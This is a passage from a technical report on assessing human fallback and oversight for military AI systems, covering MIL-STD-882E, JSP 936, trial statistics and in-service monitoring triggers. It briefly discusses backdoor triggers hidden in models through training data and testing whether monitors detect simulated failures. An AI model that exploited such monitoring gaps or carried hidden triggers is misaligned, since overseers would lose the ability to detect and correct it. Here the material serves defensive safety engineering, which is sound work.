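| Taking over | HF-08: feedback on who has control | If the AI hands over unexpectedly, does the human have enough information to take control safely? | An alarm that names the aircraft within 2 seconds |
| Independent information | HF-18: observability | Are there enough displays without AI processing to verify the true state of the system? | A second position source |
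| Staffing | HF-09: planning of resources over the short, medium and long term | Are there enough skilled people to recover the system if the AI fails? | No supervision after 18 hours awake |
| Training | HF-13: training often enough to maintain competence | Has the human seen incorrect AI advice in simulator training? | 95 per cent success in unannounced demands |

Kirwan applied the set to three prototypes, typically spending one full day with each design team. The first is a cockpit assistant that directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments, the second helps crews choose an alternative airport, and the third helps tower controllers sequence landings and take-offs. The review of the first prototype identified 27 issues for further design work or testing. The teams found the process useful, though Kirwan does not report whether the changes reduced errors.

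The questions are good at starting a discussion, but a "yes" can hide a problem. One covers both whether people trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they have learned to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes. According to the justification, the pilots and controllers did not over-trust the prototypes, but nobody had taught them to recognise aberrant behaviour. If the two parts had been separate requirements, each with its own threshold, the one on recognising malfunctions would have failed.

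Kirwan wants teams to apply human factors requirements from the earliest stages. If they wait until the design is fixed, they can make significant improvements only through training, and he considers it a poor strategy to train people to operate a badly designed system. The 0.0196 that remains even with perfect operators supports his view.

### Severity, probability and software control in MIL-STD-882

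Safety engineers on US military programmes have to enter results like these into the process set out in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard. The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Slides from NDIA (2023), a US defence industry association, describe a search for an existing non-government standard to replace it. Any replacement had to cover hazards involving people as well as hardware and software, and include formal acceptance of risk. Later NDIA slides list 62 gaps in edition E and plans for an edition F, subject to approval. Edition F does not appear to be out yet, and a US Air Force (2026) safety supplement issued on 1 May still refers to edition E.

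*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) sets out the process in eight steps. Engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk, identify measures to reduce it, reduce it, verify the reduction, have someone accept the remaining risk, and manage the risk for the rest of the system's life. The removal test and the scenarios belong to the second step, and the sum of 0.035 to the third.

To assess a risk, the engineer chooses one of four levels of severity: catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A collision that kills a helicopter crew is catastrophic. The engineer then chooses a level of probability (frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable) and reads the risk from a matrix.

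The corridor calculation covers incursions, so it needs another step to cover collisions. Suppose one incursion in 1,000 ends in a collision and the system is in service for ten years. With the standard's example values for the levels, the results are as follows.

| Design | Incursions in ten years | Probability of a collision | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geofence | 12 | 0.012 | Probable | High |
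| Geofence with the planner's position data | 1.5 | 0.0015 | Occasional | High |
| Geofence with its own position source | 0.4 | 0.0004 | Remote | Serious |

The first geofence cuts the risk to an eighth, but the rating stays the same because each level covers a wide range of risk. A programme manager who looked only at the rating might conclude that the geofence was not worth buying. The risk figures should therefore accompany the rating.

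Edition E also has a level called "eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur. Moving the patrol area so that the corridor is out of the aircraft's range would eliminate the corridor hazard, but an attentive operator cannot. The standard's order of preference for safety measures also puts removing the hazard first, followed by reducing it through the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally relying on procedures and training. Relying on an operator to watch a map without an alarm belongs to the last category.

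Software has its own assessment, which Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describes as part of the mandatory process. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories, according to how much authority it has and whether anything else can intervene:

1. *Autonomous*: the software controls the hardware and nothing can intervene in time.
2. *Semi-autonomous*: an independent safeguard has time to detect the hazard and intervene, or the software gives an operator information that requires immediate action.
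3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: several independent safeguards protect against each hazard.
4. *Influential*: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident.
5. *No safety impact*.

The surveillance system's route planner might belong in the second category while the link is working, because the operator has 60 seconds to intervene, but it belongs in the first when the link is down. For a catastrophic hazard, both categories require the most rigorous work, including code analysis and in-depth safety testing, so the designers cannot use the operator's presence as a reason to check the planner less thoroughly. To claim the third category, they would have to show that the safeguards are independent, which is hard if the map and the geofence use the planner's position data.

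### JSP 936 and the person who accepts the risk

Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and in the United States a higher risk requires a more senior person. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks, a programme executive officer can accept serious ones, and only the armed service's senior acquisition official can accept high ones. A user representative also has to agree formally to serious and high risks. In the example, the separate position source would therefore also change who has to approve the remaining risk.

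In the UK, by contrast, JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All of them now have one, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When an AI system passes from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Some projects also need approval from a central committee or ministers, depending on their risk rating. Part 2 of JSP 936, the detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a related research tool.

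Teams following JSP 936 still have to comply, where appropriate, with Defence Standard 00-056 for the safety of the whole system and 00-055 for its software. The UK Ministry of Defence explains in the policy's preface that "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" a recommended one. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI will operate, limit its behaviour within them and analyse how functions are divided between people and AI, including people's role in keeping the system safe. The limits can be on place (such as a geofence), time or function. Information on how to verify each requirement is only recommended, so a buyer who wants it has to put it in the contract. The ministry plans to review the policy at least every two years, and the current version dates from November 2024, so a new one may be close.

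Under JSP 936, the level of approval depends on the *residual risk*, the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". This definition could cause trouble with a human fallback. A geofence works as intended when it turns the aircraft, but for an operator the phrase could mean always noticing and always acting, which would bring the residual risk close to zero. Project teams should instead include the operator's estimated failure probability in the residual risk. Otherwise, somebody too junior to accept that risk could approve a design with a total of 0.035.

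Where a fast-changing operating environment makes uncertainty considerable, the policy also requires risk owners to understand that uncertainty and communicate the associated risks to everyone involved in operating the system. They could not do this with a single figure of 0.0042.

### Whether the numbers are too precise

Critics of such calculations have a good case. The human reliability methods tested at Halden gave widely different results, and adding uncertain figures together does not make the total more certain. Some inputs, such as the rate of enemy attacks, are guesses. Kirwan points out that nobody can predict when a particular design will make its users complacent, and asks how anyone could certify a safety-critical system on that basis. People also drop the caveats as figures pass from an analyst's file to a minister's briefing, and a supplier who needs a total below 0.01 can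 usually reach it by adjusting an input.

Even if the numbers are left out, anyone who approves the original design has decided that the operator is good enough, which for this corridor means failing on no more than one demand in 100. With a table, a reviewer can at least object to a particular row. The European Defence Agency's working group links the use of people as the main redundancy directly to the "quantification of uncertainty". It also calls for predictive computational models, because testing teams of people and machines in every operational context would take too much time and effort.

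The analyst can find out which conclusions depend on precise inputs by changing them one at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Without the geofence | With the geofence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.035 | 0.0042 |
| Operators fail a tenth as often in the first three conditions | 0.021 | 0.0040 |
| Operators fail ten times as often in those conditions | 0.172 | 0.0070 |
| A camera fault occupies rested operators on 30 per cent of demands | 0.073 | 0.0050 |
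| The geofence fails on 20 per cent of demands instead of 2 | 0.035 | 0.0099 |
| Position data are false on 1.2 per cent of demands instead of 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.011 |

Without the geofence, the design exceeds the limit in every row. This conclusion does not depend on the human reliability estimates being right to within a factor of ten, so the designers can act on it with some confidence. The conclusion that a geofence with the planner's position data is sufficient is much weaker. It holds even if the operator estimates are badly wrong, but it fails if the position data are false on slightly more than 1 per cent of demands.

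The analyst should therefore give the risk owner the range, without false precision, and the point at which the answer changes. The risk owner could then accept the simpler geofence for areas where false signals are rare and require the separate position source everywhere else. The simpler geofence would be hard to justify for an aircraft near a front line, where jamming and false positions are routine.

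## Testing whether the requirements are met

The corridor calculation consists of estimates, so the designers still have to test whether the operators, the geofence and the alarm perform as it assumes. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because they often reveal problems that would spoil the expensive ones.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the model | Missing scenarios, demands counted twice, unclear handovers | How quickly anyone responds |
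| Simulator trials with operators | Response times and missed signals, including in situations too dangerous to fly | How people behave when lives are at risk |
| Field trials with planted failures | Whether the real link, consoles and staff work together | How often rare failures occur, because each trial is expensive |
| Monitoring in service | Whether assumptions about demands, links and rosters hold | Within a few years, that a rare failure is rare enough |

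A review can find many safety problems before any test flight. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some procedures for passing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover to the human safe may have been unsafe. The analysis identified ways a takeover could go wrong, but measuring how often operators would succeed would require trials.

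The analyst should write down the model's predictions before the simulator trials, because an analyst who sees the results first may be tempted to adjust the model until it fits. For rested operators, the model predicts a median response time of 30 seconds, with 9 per cent of responses taking longer than 45 seconds.

The trials should also include runs without an operator. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon was looking for a test system that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, under simulated stress and with a degraded network. Running the same corridor scenarios with and without an operator would show how much of the safety comes from the operator and how much from the geofence.

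### How many trials a claim needs

If p is the true probability of failure on demand, the probability of success in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough trials that an unacceptable design would rarely get through them without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, "rarely" means at most one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For the corridor's limit of 0.01, this gives 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the limit gives almost the same answer.

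If the team allows one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 0.01, the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473.

| Trials | Failures | Failure probability supported with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.095 or less |
| 59 | 0 | 0.05 or less |
| 149 | 0 | 0.02 or less |
| 299 | 0 | 0.01 or less |
| 473 | 1 | 0.01 or less |
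| 628 | 2 | 0.01 or less |

Thirty clean trials sound reassuring, but they are compatible with a failure probability more than nine times the limit.

A good design can also fail the test. The design with the simpler geofence has an estimated failure probability of 0.0042, well below the limit, but it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 28 per cent of the time. With 473 trials and one failure allowed, it would pass 41 per cent of the time. A design with a failure probability of 0.001 would pass the first test 74 per cent of the time and the second 92 per cent of the time.

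The team has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. Suppose it plans 299 trials, has one failure and then extends the test to 473. A design with a failure probability of exactly 0.01 now has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

It is usually easier to test the parts separately. The geofence has to work on 98 per cent of demands. Demonstrating this takes 149 approaches without a failure, which a computer can simulate overnight. But separate tests do not reveal common causes of failure, so the team also needs some trials in which false position data reach the planner, the map and the geofence together.

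Timing the responses provides more information than counting successes. With 30 timed responses, the team could estimate the median to within about 11 per cent, which is enough to distinguish a median of 40 seconds from one of 30. But the estimated spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.40. The failure probability would be about 0.07 if the median and the spread were both at the unfavourable end of their ranges, and 0.0004 if both were at the favourable end. The team could therefore use 30 timed trials to show that the model is wrong, but not to show that the operator meets the limit.

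### Why people are harder to test than parts

A geofence works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an operator who has seen one planted failure will watch for the next. If this expectation cuts the time to notice the track from 12 seconds to 4, the median response falls from 30 to 22 seconds and the failure probability from 0.010 to 0.0004. The trial would then understate the operator's failure probability on an ordinary shift by a factor of 25.

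Repeated trials with the same people are not independent either. Suppose that one operator in 50 has misunderstood the map and misses every stray aircraft, while the others never fail. The average failure probability is 0.02, twice the limit. If 30 operators do ten trials each, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of them has the misunderstanding, so that all 300 trials succeed. With 300 different operators doing one trial each, that chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

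The Duke University experiment, in which participants could take over hacked drones, had both problems. Each of the 36 participants faced eight real attacks, or 288 in total, but they had received repeated warnings and knew that more might come. If the researchers had counted only each person's first attack, they would have had 36 results, and a success rate of 78 per cent would then be compatible with a true rate between about 61 and 90 per cent.

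Volunteers also tend to arrive rested, at a convenient time of day. A simulator has no helicopter crew to endanger and no mission to spoil. Real danger might sharpen an operator's attention or make the operator freeze, so it is hard to know which way its absence biases the result. The lack of a mission probably makes the operator look better, because turning a simulated aircraft away disrupts no real mission. On a real flight, an operator might hesitate for ten seconds before abandoning a target that a commander wants to watch.

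### Making the trials more realistic

In a *first-exposure trial*, each operator meets the planted failure only once, without knowing when or whether it will come. This removes most of the expectation, but limits the trial to one test per operator. A unit with ten consoles needs about 55 operators, and if none of them fails, the trial can only show that the failure probability is below about 0.053. A unit of this size could not show in this way that its operators meet a limit of 0.01, which is another reason to rely mainly on the geofence.

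The team can reuse operators if it waits long enough between trials. Operators face a real demand about once in 31 shifts, so they are not completely unprepared in service either. If the team added a planted demand once in 60 shifts, an operator would face a real or planted demand about once in 20 shifts, still rarely enough to be surprised. At 200 shifts a year, the 55 operators would complete about 183 planted trials a year. The person who misunderstands the map would still be counted several times, so the team should report results by operator as well as in total.

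To test a bored operator, the team needs long quiet periods. The planted failure should come after hours in which nothing has required action, so one trial takes most of a shift. At that rate, 299 trials would take about a year and a half of one operator's working time. A team with less time could use quiet shifts for the scenarios where attention matters most and test the others in short sessions.

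To test tired operators, the team can move people from the night roster to a simulator for the last two hours of their shift, while a colleague covers their console. Keeping volunteers awake would be easier to schedule, but it would test a kind of fatigue that the roster may not produce, and the volunteers would be at risk until they had slept. In both cases, someone should drive the participants home.

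Cutting the actual link tests things that a simulated outage leaves out. A simulator may dim the map when the link fails, whereas the real display might freeze. The team can also find out whether the ten-second timer works, what happens when all four aircraft reconnect at once, and whether operators can tell which aircraft to review first. The team should run the trial in reserved airspace, around an invented corridor that contains no helicopters, and a safety pilot with a separate link should be able to take over. The Department of Defense also recommends *runtime assurance*, a layer of software that monitors the system under test and can bring it to a safe condition if something unexpected happens. This layer must not intervene before the operator has had the full 60 seconds, or the trial will test the layer instead of the operator.

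The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a US think tank, wants test safety policies to reflect the different risk to human life when no one is on board. This could allow more ambitious field trials, but people on the ground and in other aircraft are still at risk, so some failures should not be tested in open airspace. For example, broadcasting false navigation signals could mislead other aircraft, so engineers should feed these signals to the receiver by cable.

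A team can simulate an operator fainting by secretly asking the first operator to stop responding, then measure how long the monitor, the supervisor and the second operator take to restore control. The people being tested are the supervisor and the second operator.

Unannounced tests involve some deception. Operators can agree in advance to a planted failure at an unspecified time in the next few months, and the team should explain it to them afterwards. Operators also need a code word for a real emergency and a promise that the results will not be used to discipline them, because if they fear punishment, they will warn one another about the tests.

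### From the gaps of 2023 to current guidance

Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, found little or no consensus on how to test AI systems that people oversee. One of her examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system had difficulty identifying a possible threat, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted. A trial with attentive drivers might have missed both weaknesses.

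Cummings also observed that companies prefer simulation because it is cheaper and faster, although nobody had established how much of the testing should happen in the real world. She was concerned that small software changes could have unexpected effects on the people who use the system. She called for routine tests with people after deployment whenever the software changed meaningfully, but acknowledged that researchers still had to define "meaningful".

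The same year, a committee of the US National Academies examined how the Air Force tests AI. In its chapter on operational risks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the committee concluded that the Air Force cannot test for every possible cyber breach or every trigger that an attacker might have hidden in a model through its training data. The committee therefore recommended making the model fail through a simulated attack and checking whether the monitoring system detects the failure. The same approach works for a human monitor. The team can test whether the operator notices the route planner sending an aircraft towards the corridor without knowing why the planner might do so.

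Pentagon guidance has since become more specific about the operator. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. Programmes must plan how to evaluate people and machines as a team, and use simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. The manual sets no minimum number of trials. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual would not cover the surveillance planner if it had learned its routes by reinforcement learning.

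Two 2025 guidebooks from the Department of Defense cover earlier, developmental testing. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), published in February, recommends testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust during development to avoid costly rework. The September guidebook, on autonomous systems, advises testers to measure stress, workload and fatigue. For a system with a human on the loop, it says they should test whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. The department concedes that its measures for human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature, and warns that these methods assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress.

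The European Defence Agency's white paper makes recommendations on test infrastructure and on moving towards more runtime assurance. As with JSP 936 in Britain, a buyer would still have to write the trials with operators into the contract.

American programmes may now be able to avoid some of this testing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that a Pentagon board can waive testing requirements that do not come from statute. The department also requires adoption of the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. In 30 days, a programme could run thousands of automated tests, but the 55 operators would complete only about 15 planted trials.

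GAO, the US congressional audit office, has pressed the Pentagon to involve testers in acquisition strategies, test iteratively and seek continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that a Pentagon letter of 19 October 2026 makes competitions, exercises and combat performance the basis for deciding which autonomous systems to expand. Combat is realistic, but operators rarely have to take over, so it is a slow way to learn how reliably they do. Even if the surveillance operators dealt successfully with all 35 or so demands in a year, the record would support only the claim that their probability of failure per demand is no higher than about 0.08.

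### Signs of an unsound assessment

A reviewer can often recognise a weak assessment from the test report without repeating any trials:

- All the participants were alert. The report should state the time of day, how long each person had been awake and how long they had been on duty. If it gives only their age and experience, they were probably tested at their best.
- The report gives an average without the slowest responses. If 97 responses take 30 seconds and three take 90, the average is a comfortable 31.8 seconds, but the operator has failed in 3 per cent of trials.
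- A scenario disappeared after operators failed it. Suppose a team runs five scenarios 60 times each and has six failures, all in one scenario. If it drops that scenario as unrealistic, it can report 240 clean trials, although operators failed in 2 per cent of the trials it ran.
- The software changed after the trials. Results from an earlier version still count if the update cannot affect the planner's behaviour, the display or the timing, but the team has to show this.
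- The response times leave out the trials in which the operator never responded.
- A few people did most of the trials, and the team counted every trial as independent.

First-exposure trials are hard to repeat after frequent updates because they need operators who have not recently seen a planted failure. The team can rerun the automated geofence tests after every update, but it should reserve first-exposure trials for updates that change what the operator sees or how the planner behaves.

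### When service data should trigger a new analysis

The Department of Defense requires programme managers to define the criteria that will trigger further testing after a system enters service. The analyst can derive these criteria from the assumptions in the calculation. These thresholds for the surveillance system are invented, like its other figures.

| What the unit logs | Assumption in the analysis | Trigger |
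|---|---|---|
| Demands | About 3 a month | 8 or more in one month |
| Link downtime | 1.5 per cent of flight hours | More than 3 per cent in one month, or repeated outages during demands |
| Rested operators' responses over 45 seconds | 2 or 3 a year | 7 or more in a year |
| False position during a demand | Once in about seven years | Any confirmed case |
| Supervision after more than 18 hours awake | Never | More than one case in a month |

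If the assumptions are right, chance alone would produce eight demands in a month only about once in eight years. A lower threshold would detect a real change sooner but would also cause more unnecessary work. The slow responses, in which the operator still prevented the incursion, are especially useful because they can show that the margin is shrinking before anyone fails.

An unusually low number of demands also deserves attention. The planner may have improved, but the unit may also have stopped recording successful interventions.

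Some changes should trigger a new analysis before any data arrive. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, a surveillance aircraft relies on satellite navigation in a low-intensity conflict and is then needed in a conflict where satellite navigation is unavailable. For the corridor system, a similar move would undermine the assumption that false positions are rare. Adding aircraft, cutting staff or moving the corridor would also change the inputs.

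Other changes are too gradual to notice from day to day. The National Academies committee warned that dirt on a sensor or a slowly changing landscape can gradually degrade an AI model, and that even an update to the sensor's software can alter the data the model receives. The unit should therefore compare each month's results with the original test results as well as with the previous month's.

The analyst may need weeks to find out why a trigger was reached. The unit can keep flying in the meantime if it moves the patrol area far enough away that a stray aircraft would take several minutes to reach the corridor.
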